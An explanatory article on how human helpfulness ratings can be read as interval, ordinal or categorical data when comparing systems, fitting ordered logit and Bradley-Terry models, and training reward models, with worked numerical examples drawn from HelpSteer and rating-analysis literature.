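# Treating human ratings as interval, ordinal or categorical data when training reward models and checking LLM judges

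## Graded ratings and the three ways to read them

Developers of large language models (LLMs) ask people to rate the models' responses. A rater reads a prompt and one or two responses, then picks a grade from a short ordered list, such as the numbers 1 to 5 or a set of phrases like "slightly better". Developers use these grades to train reward models and to check LLM judges.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers use these numbers to train another model, reinforcing its high-scoring outputs so that it writes more of what raters liked. An LLM judge, sometimes called an "autograder", is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade outputs in place of a person. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judge in the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks writes a detailed comparison of two responses, then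 gives a verdict on which is better.

In both uses, someone has to decide what the grades mean as numbers. A 4 is better than a 3, but the gap between them may not equal the gap between a 3 and a 2. An average, a training loss or an agreement statistic can change depending on whether we treat those gaps as equal.

### One pair of responses, three formats

HelpSteer is a series of human-rated datasets from NVIDIA. In their guidelines for raters, Wang and colleagues include a prompt that asks for four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, listed with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 labels its items d to g and proposes planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. Response 2 uses capital letters, and two of its four items, respiration and exercise, consume oxygen.

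A rater who grades each response separately gives a single-response rating. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses five grades of helpfulness and describes each in words. The top grade is for a response that is extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request, the middle grade is for one that helps in part but misses the overall goal in some way, and the bottom grade is for one of no use at all. The grades are numbered 0 to 4, one lower than the familiar 1 to 5. On the 1 to 5 numbering, a rater might give Response 1 a 5 and Response 2 a 2.

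In a graded comparison, the rater sees both responses and judges which is better and by how much. In HelpSteer, −3 means Response 1 is much better, −2 better and −1 slightly better, while +3, +2 and +1 mean the same for Response 2. Under the guidelines, the oxygen pair gets a −3. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, call these seven-level labels. The published scores do have seven levels, but raters had only six options, because Wang and colleagues left out 0 to discourage noncommittal answers. A 0 arises only when they average the three most similar judgements and round the result. For example, −1, −1 and +1 average to −1/3, which rounds to 0. About 22% of their pairs scored 0, and they excluded those pairs from training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, followed the same procedure for a set of more than 40,000 pairs.

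The third format is a binary choice, and here the rater simply picks Response 1.

The same response wins this pair in all three formats, but only the two separate ratings record how good each response is. The comparison records the size of the gap, so a −3 could describe either an excellent response beside a middling one or a middling one beside a useless one. The binary choice records only which response is better.

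The rating formats don't guarantee equal steps. Under the HelpSteer guidelines, raters choose "slightly better" for small differences in clarity or formatting, when the answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. They choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other is not. These are different kinds of fault, and nobody calibrated the steps between ratings to be equal. Because the scale has no zero, −1 and +1 are adjacent options, as are −1 and −2, but the first pair is two units apart and the second pair is one.

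### Which recodings leave the conclusion alone

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members still disagreed at the end. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how one can change the numbers without making the scale unfit for its purpose. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, restates the reasoning behind this distinction. If two numberings are equally legitimate and a conclusion holds under only one of them, something must be wrong with the conclusion.

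Suppose three raters grade response A as 3, 3, 3 and response B as 2, 2, 4. The means are 3 and 2.67, so A leads.

On the interval reading, the steps between grades are equal, and only linear recodings, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, are harmless. Renumbering the grades 0 to 4 gives means of 2 for A and 1.67 for B, so A still leads. On the ordinal reading, only the order counts, so any increasing recoding is allowed. Replacing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 raises B's mean to 3.33 while A's stays at 3, which reverses the result. The medians, 3 for A and 2 for B, keep their order under every such recoding. On the categorical reading (Stevens's word is "nominal"), the numbers are labels that can be swapped freely, like those on football shirts. We can still count the ratings and report that A's raters were unanimous and B's split two to one, but we can't say that A is better,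 because that claim uses the order.

| Reading | Harmless recodings | Summaries that survive | Loss it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | mean, standard deviation | regression (squared error) |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | median, percentiles | ordered model |
| Categorical | any one-to-one relabelling | counts, most common grade | classification (cross-entropy) |

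Stevens also defined a ratio scale, which requires a true zero that helpfulness grades do not have. He drew the boundaries between scales strictly, and classed even rank-order correlation as an interval statistic because, he argued, it assumes equal gaps between successive ranks.

The last column of the table follows the contrast that Afsharrad and colleagues draw between regression, where outputs are continuous, classification, where categories are unrelated, and ordinal regression, which keeps the grades discrete and in order. With squared error, a prediction two grades off adds four times as much loss as a prediction one grade off, wherever on the scale the miss occurs. A classifier gives each of the five grades its own probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true grade. If the rater chose 5, the loss is the same whether the classifier put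 the rest of its probability on 4 or on 1. Ordinal regression is between the two, because it fixes the order of the grades in advance but estimates how wide each one is.

In practice, researchers don't always follow the table. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call the HelpSteer2 grades ordinal when they choose an agreement statistic, but train their reward model with squared error, which treats them as interval data. Stevens wrote that most scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly, nobody should compute means on them, but he allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for doing so because it often led to fruitful results. The means are wrong to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal, so whether to use them is an empirical question about how unequal the steps are and whether the inequality is enough to change a conclusion.

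Statisticians have objected to Stevens's typology. Hand reports the oldest complaint, that statistical procedures make assumptions about distributions, not about types of scale. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson protested that software designers had revived Stevens's categories without addressing the classical criticisms.

Lumley (2021), in *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, objects to treating ordinal methods as the cautious option, because an order on the grades does not give an order on sets of grades. In the example above, two of B's raters were less satisfied than A's and one was more satisfied. Preferring A means judging that the two lower grades outweigh the higher one. Comparing medians also involves a judgement about that trade-off, since the median depends only on the middle grade and would not change if B's 4 were a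 5. Lumley concludes that ordinal analyses do not make weaker assumptions. Anyone who does not weigh the grades against one another must assume either that no such trade-offs exist or that it does not matter how they are settled. The objection is sound, so the ordinal reading needs as much defence as the interval one. The recoding test is still useful, because a conclusion that holds under every plausible increasing recoding does not depend on the disputed step sizes.

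### The latent scale and its thresholds

An ordered model assumes that each response has a position s on an unobserved continuous line, called the latent scale. Noise shifts a rater's impression of the response up or down from s. Each grade covers one stretch of the line, and the rater reports the grade whose stretch contains the impression. The boundaries between stretches are called thresholds, or cutpoints. Five grades need four thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄.

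The rater gives grade k or lower exactly when the impression falls at or below τₖ. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability of that is

P(grade ≤ k) = σ(τₖ − s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the ordered logit model. The probability of grade k alone is σ(τₖ − s) − σ(τₖ₋₁ − s), where the lowest grade's interval extends to minus infinity and the highest grade's to plus infinity. Fitting the model means adjusting the latent values and the thresholds together to minimise the negative log probability of the grades raters chose.

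Take thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 2 and a response at s = 1. The chances of a grade of at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 are σ(−3) = 0.047, σ(−2) = 0.119, σ(−1) = 0.269 and σ(1) = 0.731. The chance of exactly 4 is therefore 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. If the rater did give a 4, the loss is 0.77; if the rater gave a 1, it is 3.05. Moving the response along the line changes the whole set of probabilities:

| Latent value | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean grade |
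|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 4.32 |

Equal steps on the latent scale raise the mean grade by 0.60 and then by 0.48. Near the top, much of an improvement doesn't show up in the grade because a rater cannot give more than a 5.

Thresholds depend on the raters as well as on the wording of the grades. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's raters handled the general, science and coding prompts, and their scores cluster around −2 and +2. Another vendor's raters handled the multilingual prompts, and their scores peak near 0. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first vendor may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. The first explanation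 would mean a change in the model's thresholds, and the second a change in the latent differences. Grade frequencies alone cannot distinguish between them, because either change can produce the same frequencies.

The equal steps on an ordered logit's latent scale come from the model's assumption about noise, since the ratings contain only order. In the model, the log-odds of a grade above k equal s − τₖ, so one unit of latent value multiplies the odds of clearing any threshold by e, about 2.7. Applying any increasing function to both the latent line and its thresholds leaves the probability of every grade unchanged, so no rating could be evidence against the stretched version. Only the assumption that the noise is logistic and equally wide everywhere rules it out.

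The choice of noise distribution also changes the relative widths of the grades on the latent scale. Normal noise gives the ordered probit model, which is equally defensible, and either model fits the grade probabilities in the middle row of the table exactly. Under logistic noise, grades 2 and 3 are equally wide and grade 4 is twice as wide. Under normal noise, with the same probabilities, grade 3 is about 15% wider than grade 2, and grade 4 is two and a half times as wide. Many responses that share one set of thresholds would give some evidence for one distribution over the other, but the analyst still has to assume some distribution before the latent numbers have a spacing.

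The model also makes Lumley's assumption. A response with a higher latent value has a better chance of clearing every threshold, so the model cannot represent a response that gets both more high grades and more low grades than a bland rival. Lumley considers this kind of ordering a strong assumption, though often a sensible one. If two sets of observed grades cross, as A's and B's did, then under the model the crossing is due to small samples.

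### Binary choices and the Bradley-Terry model

With a binary choice there are only two outcomes, and the usual model is Bradley-Terry. It gives each response a reward r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

If A's reward is 2.0 and B's is 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the rater's choice, so it is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B.

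This is binary logistic regression with the reward difference as its only input and no intercept. It is also the ordered logit with two grades. If r_A − r_B replaces s, the lower grade means "B is better", and the single threshold is fixed at 0, the formula gives P(B preferred) = σ(0 − (r_A − r_B)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability that B is preferred. A graded comparison adds more thresholds on the reward difference.

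Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, because the model uses only the differences between them. Wang and colleagues point out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward gives an equivalent model, so a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. The best reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference produced values from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one of its pair. A regression model that has learned the 0 to 4 grades keeps their meaning, so a prediction near 3 means "mostly helpful" on any prompt. Within a single prompt, differences between Bradley-Terry rewards do behave like interval measurements, in units of log-odds, provided again that the logistic curve is the right one.

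### Where the choice comes up

A project can read the same ratings in different ways at different stages, as HelpSteer2 did. To combine raters' grades, the team dropped outliers and averaged the rest, which treats the steps between grades as equal. They measured agreement with a statistic that also assumes equal steps, since it counts a disagreement of four grades sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. They trained the reward model by squared error and then added its predictions for helpfulness, correctness and coherence in a weighted sum, so a step on one attribute was always worth a fixed number of steps on another. But they used only the order of the helpfulness scores to build pairs for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In each pair, the response with the higher score was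 preferred, and ties were discarded.

The developer of an LLM judge must also decide how to turn its output into a score, either by taking the single grade it prints or by averaging all five grades, weighted by the probability it gives each. The developer may then use a calibration set, a small collection of items that people have also graded, to map those scores to the human scale, and must choose whether the map is a straight line, any increasing curve or a separate correction for each grade. Anyone comparing several systems using grades from many raters must decide whether to treat those raters as sharing one set of thresholds.

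## When averaging ratings gives the wrong answer

The simplest use of single-response ratings is to decide which of two systems is better. Raters grade responses from both, and the developer picks the system with the higher average grade. This treats the grades as interval data, which is often harmless. But when one system is much less consistent than the other, the result can depend on which numbers the developer assigns to the grades.

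### Two systems and one disputed step

Suppose raters give each system 100 ratings.

| System | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 3.90 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 50 | 3.84 |

A's mean rating is 0.06 higher than B's. If the developer counts the top grade as 6 instead of 5, the means become 4.10 for A and 4.34 for B, so B leads by 0.24. Win rates also favour B. When one rating is drawn at random from each system, B's is higher 45.4% of the time, A's is higher 32.6% of the time, and they tie 22% of the time.

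The reversal comes from the cumulative distributions, meaning the share of ratings at or below each grade.

| System | 1 or lower | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Write g₁ for the gap between grades 1 and 2, g₂ for the gap between 2 and 3, and so on. Then

mean of A − mean of B = 0.12 g₁ + 0.22 g₂ + 0.02 g₃ − 0.30 g₄.

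Each coefficient is B's cumulative share minus A's. The sum is 0.06 when every gap is 1, and −0.24 when g₄ is 2. If the other gaps stay at 1, A and B tie at g₄ = 1.2, and B leads above that. Anyone who prefers A because of its mean is therefore assuming that the step from 4 to 5 is worth less than 1.2 times each of the other steps, which the ratings can neither support nor refute.

The sign can flip because the two cumulative distributions cross. B has more ratings than A at both the bottom and the top of the scale, so the coefficients have different signs. If B's ratings had been 12, 10, 20, 48 and 10, its cumulative shares would have been 0.12, 0.22, 0.42 and 0.90. Each is larger than A's, so every coefficient would be positive and A would have the higher mean under any increasing numbering of the grades. Statisticians say that A stochastically dominates B when A's share of ratings at or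 below each grade is never larger than B's and is smaller for at least one grade.

Collecting more ratings doesn't settle a crossing. With 100 ratings per system, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.16, so A's lead of 0.06 is well within the noise. A t test is the usual check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. With 10,000 ratings per system in the same proportions, A would be significantly better by this test on the 1 to 5 numbering, but B would be significantly better when the top grade is numbered 6 instead of 5.

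### False alarms, misses and inversions

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) examined how psychologists analyse such ratings and what can go wrong. They surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for ratings on a short agreement scale. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats the grades as interval numbers. The teaching notes *Ordinal Models* put the count at 68 articles.

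Other fields are less uniform. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey of text generation research in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the ratings as interval data, and only one justified doing so. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction. Of 257 tests across several conditions, 71 were forms of analysis of variance, which extends the t test to more than two groups. Only ten analyses in the whole sample used an ordered model.

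Liddell and Kruschke showed that comparing mean grades can produce three kinds of error. A false alarm is a difference in mean grade when the latent means are equal. A miss is no difference in mean grade when the latent means differ. An inversion puts the groups in the wrong order. Kruschke's blog post announcing the paper, *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), reproduces the figure behind this argument. The figure plots the mean grade against the latent mean and the latent standard deviation, and shows that many combinations of the two can produce the same mean grade.

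A small calculation using an ordered probit produces all three errors. Its thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and this even spacing is as favourable to averaging as possible.

| Group | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.0 | 1 | 3.93 |
| Q | 4.0 | 3 | 3.49 |
| R | 4.5 | 3 | 3.72 |
| S | 5.0 | 3 | 3.93 |

Averaging the grades gives a false alarm for P and Q, whose mean grades differ by 0.44 even though their latent means are the same. It misses the difference between P and S, which have the same mean grade but are a full unit apart on the latent scale. It also inverts the order of P and R, because R is higher on the latent scale but has a lower mean grade.

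The errors in the table come from the ends of the scale. When the latent spread is wide, many impressions land far above the top threshold, but each still counts as a 5. Impressions far below the bottom threshold likewise count as a 1, but a group centred near the top loses more from the cap at 5 than it gains from the floor at 1, so its mean grade falls. Unequal steps can't be the cause here, although Bürkner and Vuorre's (2019) tutorial, summarising Liddell and Kruschke, lists a problem with the response categories first among three.

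The false alarms and inversions in this comparison would not occur if every group had the same standard deviation and the same thresholds. The group with the higher latent mean would then be more likely to exceed each threshold, so its average rating would also be higher. The risk is therefore greatest when one system is steady and the other erratic, as with A and B. According to Liddell and Kruschke, asking raters several questions and averaging the answers doesn't help.

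### What robustness protects

The best-known defence of averaging is Norman (2010), *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*. Norman defends parametric tests, such as the t test, which assume that the data follow a particular kind of distribution. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a journal guide, endorses his case. According to the guide, Norman used real and simulated data to show that these tests work on ordinal ratings and are generally more robust than non-parametric tests.

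Fayers (2011), in *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*, agreed with most of Norman's article but added that robustness here mainly means that a test keeps its stated rate of false alarms when the data are not normal. A test can keep that rate at 5% and still miss many real differences, and Fayers showed that this loss of power can be severe.

Norman disagrees with Liddell and Kruschke less than it seems, because he counts false alarms against mean grades and they count them against latent means. A t test on groups P and Q tests whether their mean grades differ. They differ by 0.44, so a test that detects this is correct. The result is a false alarm only if the question was about latent means. Robustness therefore addresses the concern that skewed ratings will make a t test find differences in mean grade that don't exist. It doesn't establish that the mean grade is the right quantity to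 compare, which is the only point in dispute for systems A and B.

### How much power the interval reading costs

Even when averaging gets the direction of a difference right, it can require more ratings than necessary to detect that difference. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) measured the loss of power in human evaluations of generated text. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size.

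Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordered probit models to existing ratings of outputs such as summaries, chat replies and restaurant descriptions to get realistic threshold spacings and realistic variation among raters and items. They then simulated comparisons of two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 items per system, 3 or 10 ratings per item and 25 items per rater. The true difference between the systems was a quarter, a half, three quarters or the whole of the average distance between adjacent thresholds. They ran 100 simulated experiments for each combination and analysed each experiment with both a linear model, which treats grades as interval data, and an ordered probit. Both models allowed for differences among raters and items.

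The ordered probit had more power than the linear model throughout, and its advantage was largest for small differences and noisy ratings. With 50 items it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Nine of the 12 system differences estimated from real data were smaller than 0.46 on the latent scale, about three quarters of a threshold gap. At an ordinary sample size of 100 items with 3 ratings each, only the ordered probit could detect a difference of that size 80% of the time. The exception was when variance was low, where the linear model could too.

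Howcroft and Rieser's simulation does not support their conclusion that an ordinal model will always give more reliable results. They generated the data from an ordered probit, which gave the ordered probit the advantage of being the true model. With 100 runs per setting, an estimated power of 80% also has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The halving of the required items is best taken as the gain a developer could see if ratings really do arise from a latent scale with normal noise. The simulated effect was also a shift in the latent mean, which is a favourable case for averaging because the better system tends to have the higher mean grade too. The study therefore supports the charge that averaging wastes data, but it does not show how often averaging picks the wrong winner.

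### What an average assumes about preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky arrive at the same practice through economics. They treat a text-generating system as a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it might write. A rater's grade estimates the text's utility, or its benefit to the rater, and the average grade estimates the system's expected utility. On this view, the gaps g₁ to g₄ are differences in utility, and moving the top grade from 5 to 6 is a claim that raters value an excellent response more than the printed 5 indicates.

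Average ratings match raters' preferences only if the sizes of the gaps between ratings are meaningful, which economists call cardinal utility, and raters prefer whichever system has the higher expected utility. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that people have such preferences if they meet four conditions. One of these, independence, often fails for text generators. It requires that someone who prefers X to Y still prefer X when the same third system is mixed into both. Suppose X and Y never produce offensive text, but the third system sometimes does. A company might then refuse to release either mixture and no longer care which is better, although the mixture containing X still has the higher expected utility.

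Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that rounding alone can reverse a preference, even when the steps between grades are equal. They assume that a rater places utility on a line from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole grade. Suppose every text from X has utility 3.0 and so gets a grade of 3. Half of Y's texts have utility 2.1 and round up to 3, and the other half have utility 3.1 and round up to 4. Y's mean utility is 2.6, but its mean grade is 3.5. The rater prefers X by 0.4, yet the average grades favour Y by 0.5, because rounding adds 0.9 to Y's average and nothing to X's. In general, the order reverses when rounding adds more to the worse system's average than to the better one's, and the difference exceeds the true gap between them. Rounding adds less than one grade, so it can reverse only close comparisons, but many published improvements are small.

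To test whether averaging ratings gives wrong answers in practice, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked 90 crowdworkers to judge stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model. Each worker read five stories per writer and rated each story from 1 to 5. The workers also estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another, a method called system-level probabilistic assessment. The researchers expected five results: each larger model would beat the next smaller one (three comparisons), human stories would beat the smallest model's, and human stories would tie with the largest model's. The probability estimates matched all five. The averaged ratings matched two and ranked human stories significantly below the largest model's.

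This experiment is weaker evidence against averaging than the theory is. The mean ratings put all four models in the expected order, but two of the gaps, 0.32 and 0.24, were not statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that low power can't explain this, because they calculate that every test had power close to 1. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since a test with that much power to detect a gap of the observed size would almost always have found it significant. The expected tie between people and the largest model is also doubtful. It is based on an earlier finding that readers could not tell the two apart, but readers may prefer one set of stories even if they can't tell who wrote them. The workers also answered a different question under each method, and nobody fitted an ordered model to the ratings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of averaging from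 the effect of rating stories one at a time.

### Rank tests make the trade-off out of sight

A developer who distrusts mean ratings may use a rank test, which uses only the order of the ratings. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test in effect compares the two win rates from the example, 45.4% and 32.6%. Assigning different numbers to the ratings doesn't change these rates as long as the order stays the same, so B stays ahead.

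The trade-offs Lumley describes in *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* also apply here. A rank test returns an ordering even when none makes sense, and it gives more weight to common grades than to rare ones. Lumley doubts that this weighting is usually right. The test also counts a pairing where system A scores 3 and system B scores 2 the same as one where A scores 5 and B scores 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly object to win rates because people may reject a system that wins most pairings if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

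Win rates can also be circular, as Lumley notes. Suppose system X always gets a 3. System Y gets a 4 on 60% of prompts and a 1 on the rest, and system Z gets a 2 on 60% and a 5 on the rest. In random pairings, Y beats X 60% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats Y 64% of the time. No leaderboard can be consistent with all three results. Lumley cites a mathematical result that, under mild conditions, any consistent ranking of all possible rating distributions must depend on a single number for each distribution. That number need not be the ordinary mean, but anyone ranking many systems has to choose some summary and accept its trade-offs. Using a mean with openly chosen grade values at least makes those trade-offs visible.

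Some tests that people use as rank tests still depend on equal steps between grades. Syiem and Velloso point to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which researchers use when the same rater grades both systems. It subtracts one grade from the other before it ranks the differences, so a change from 1 to 3 outranks a change from 4 to 5. The signed-rank test was the most common of the named pairwise tests in their sample, with 61 uses. Another 60 analyses used the aligned rank transform, which averages the raw grades before the ranking step. A test can therefore be non-parametric without treating grades as ordinal, while the ordered probit is a parametric model that respects their order.

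Rank tests are safe where dominance is plausible. Lumley gives the example for which Wilcoxon proposed his test, a comparison of two fly sprays by the percentage of flies each killed.

### Comparing whole distributions

In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) recommend checking whether one distribution dominates the other before choosing between means and ranks. They argue that a difference in means or medians fairly represents the whole comparison when one distribution dominates, but that no single measure of location does so when the distributions cross.

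Four models have been proposed for comparing two sets of ratings. In the null model, the distributions are identical. In the shift model, every threshold differs between the sets by the same amount, as in the usual ordered probit. In the dominance model, the thresholds can differ by varying amounts but always in the same direction. In the unconstrained model, the distributions may cross. An analyst compares the models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicted the observed ratings than another did.

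Their clearest crossing in real data comes from a March 2020 survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center. Respondents rated how Donald Trump and their own state officials were handling the Covid-19 pandemic, and each question received more than 11,000 answers.

| Rated | Excellent | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 24% | 25% | 19% | 32% |
| State officials | 21% | 49% | 22% | 8% |

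Trump got more ratings at both extremes than state officials did, and the unconstrained model beat the others by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Schnuerch and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether people thought he had done better or worse than the officials. When they split the sample by party, Trump's ratings dominated among Republicans and the state officials' ratings dominated among Democrats.

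Splitting the data is useful when comparing AI systems. For example, if B's low grades all come from mathematics prompts, separate comparisons for mathematics and everything else may each have a clear winner.

Their verdict on the combined sample is too strict, though. Trump leads by 3 percentage points at "excellent", but state officials lead by 21 points in the share rated at least "good" and by 24 points in the share rated at least "fair". By the gap formula from the first example, Trump would have the higher mean only if the step from "good" to "excellent" were more than 15 times as wide as each of the other steps. Hardly anyone would defend that numbering, whereas for systems A and B a ratio of 1.2 was enough. The Bayes factor leaves almost no doubt that the distributions cross, but even a near-certain crossing can be too small to change the conclusion.

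### Is the latent mean the right target?

Liddell and Kruschke call a result an error when it disagrees with the latent mean. This assumes that we want to know the latent mean, which itself depends on other assumptions.

We can fit an ordered probit to the ratings of systems A and B, giving each system its own spread. With A's latent mean set to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, B's mean is about 1.1 and its standard deviation about 4. The model therefore ranks B clearly above A, whereas the mean rating put A slightly ahead. But the mean of a normal curve is also its median, so comparing latent means here is close to comparing median ratings. A's median rating is 4, and B's falls on the boundary between 4 and 5. The median doesn't reflect how bad B's worst responses are.

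Recoding can reverse the lead in latent means, just as it could for mean grades. Replacing every latent value x with −e^(−x/5) and moving the thresholds to match leaves the grade probabilities unchanged, but stretches the low end of the scale and shrinks the high end. The means become about −1.02 for A and −1.11 for B, so A now leads. Schnuerch and colleagues make the general point that a constant shift between two groups depends on the latent distribution the analyst chose, while dominance holds whichever distribution is chosen, and even if none is.

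Another of Kruschke's blog posts, *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), compares star ratings for two films, labelled Cases 5 and 6. A t test strongly favours one film, while an ordered probit, which fits the ratings much better, strongly favours the other. A reader commented that going from Case 5 to Case 6 mostly means turning one-star ratings into four-star ratings, yet the ordered probit gives Case 6 a lower latent mean.

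The rating counts may explain this. *Ordinal Data Analysis* (Kruschke and Liddell, 2018) lists the fifth film in its data, apparently Case 5, as *Miss Sloane*, with 180, 60, 48, 120 and 793 ratings from one star to five. About 66% are five-star ratings. For a normal curve to have 66% of its area above the top threshold, its mean must lie about 0.41 standard deviations above that threshold. More one-star ratings widen the fitted curve, and if the five-star share stays the same, a wider curve has a higher mean. Replacing four-star ratings with one-star ratings could therefore raise a film's latent mean, which no sensible measure of quality should allow.

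The same reader blamed the prior, the distribution a Bayesian model starts with before any data are included, because one film had ten times as many ratings as the other. But the film with fewer ratings still had about 1,200, so the prior would have to be very narrow to matter much. Kruschke replied that the model accounts for the number of ratings, but he agreed that the latent mean is not the only guide to a film's quality. The standard deviation is also informative, and the reviewers are not a random sample because they chose to submit ratings.

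A good fit means the model describes how often each grade occurs, but it cannot show that a developer should maximise the latent mean, which is the centre of the fitted curve. The case for using the latent mean is strongest when the fitted curves have similar spreads, and the mean grade then tends to produce the same ranking.

### Checking a comparison before reporting it

A developer can find out whether a comparison is fragile with four calculations, none of which needs new ratings.

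Plotting the two cumulative distributions together, or the difference between them at each grade, shows whether the curves cross. If they don't, one system dominates, and no recoding that keeps the grades in order can change which system has the higher mean. Sampling noise can create or hide a small crossing, so it helps to resample the prompts with replacement many times and count how often the curves cross. The Bayes factors of Schnuerch and colleagues are a more formal alternative.

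If the curves cross, it is worth trying other numberings. Doubling the top step turns A's lead of 0.06 into a deficit of 0.24. Doubling the bottom step instead, on the view that a useless response is much worse than a poor one, raises A's lead to 0.18. A's lead disappears when the top step is 1.2 times as wide as the others, and this ratio is worth reporting so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

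The next step is to fit an ordered model with a separate spread for each system. The spreads are as useful as the means, since a ratio of four to one shows that B is the erratic system. If the latent means and the mean grades rank the systems differently, the developer should check which end of the scale causes the difference rather than simply adopt the latent ranking.

Last, the developer should report the share of ratings at or above a grade that matters to users. That grade should be chosen before looking at the results, because it can determine which system comes out ahead. All of A's ratings are 3 or better, compared with 78% of B's. The systems are nearly level at 4 or better, with 70% for A and 68% for B, but only 20% of A's ratings are a 5, compared with 50% of B's. B is probably unsuitable for a tool that answers customers unsupervised, because 22% of its ratings are 1 or 2. It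 is more attractive for a writing aid whose user asks for three drafts and keeps the best. If the drafts' ratings are independent, B produces at least one 5 about 88% of the time, and A about 49%.

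## Training a reward model on ratings of single responses

A reward model predicts grades for responses that nobody has rated. Developers usually start with a language model and add a small output layer, called a head, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into one or more numbers. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how far its output is from the raters' grades. When raters disagree, no single number can match all their grades, so the choice of loss determines what the model learns to predict.

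### What each loss estimates

Suppose four raters grade the same response 1, 1, 5 and 5. It might be a long answer that half of them found thorough and half found tedious.

Minimizing squared error trains a reward model to predict the mean rating. If four raters grade a response 1, 1, 5 and 5, a prediction of 3 is two grades off each time, for a total loss of 16. A prediction of 2 has a loss of 20, and a prediction of 5 has a loss of 32. The model therefore learns to predict 3, even though no rater gave that grade.

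Minimising absolute error gives the median. For these raters, every prediction from 1 to 5 has the same total error of 8, so all of them minimise the loss. Quantile loss generalises absolute error by weighting errors differently when the prediction is too low and when it is too high. To estimate the 90th percentile, it multiplies the error by 0.9 when the prediction is too low and by 0.1 when it is too high, which makes 5 the best prediction for these raters. Quantiles, including the median, suit the ordinal reading because renumbering the grades doesn't change which grade a quantile picks out, as long as the grades stay in order.

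A classification head trained with cross-entropy learns a probability of 0.5 for grade 1 and 0.5 for grade 5, with a loss of 0.69 per rating.

An ordered logit with fixed thresholds and noise fits this response badly. With the thresholds used earlier (−2, −1, 0 and 2), the best latent value is 0. The model then gives grades 1 and 5 a probability of 0.12 each and puts the other 0.76 on grades nobody chose. Its loss is 2.13 per rating, worse than the 1.61 from giving every grade a probability of 0.2. A head that also predicts the width of the noise can do better, since noise ten times as wide raises the probabilities of grades 1 and 5 to 0.45 each. But even this head could not represent ratings split between 2 and 4 with none at 3.

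A developer who trains a classification head still needs one number to use as the reward, and usually takes the mean of the predicted distribution. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, the mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, the same reward that training with squared error gives. The two methods would produce the same rewards with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but one may learn better than the other when data is limited. The classification head also predicts how the ratings are distributed, so it shows that the raters were split, which the single number from squared error does not.

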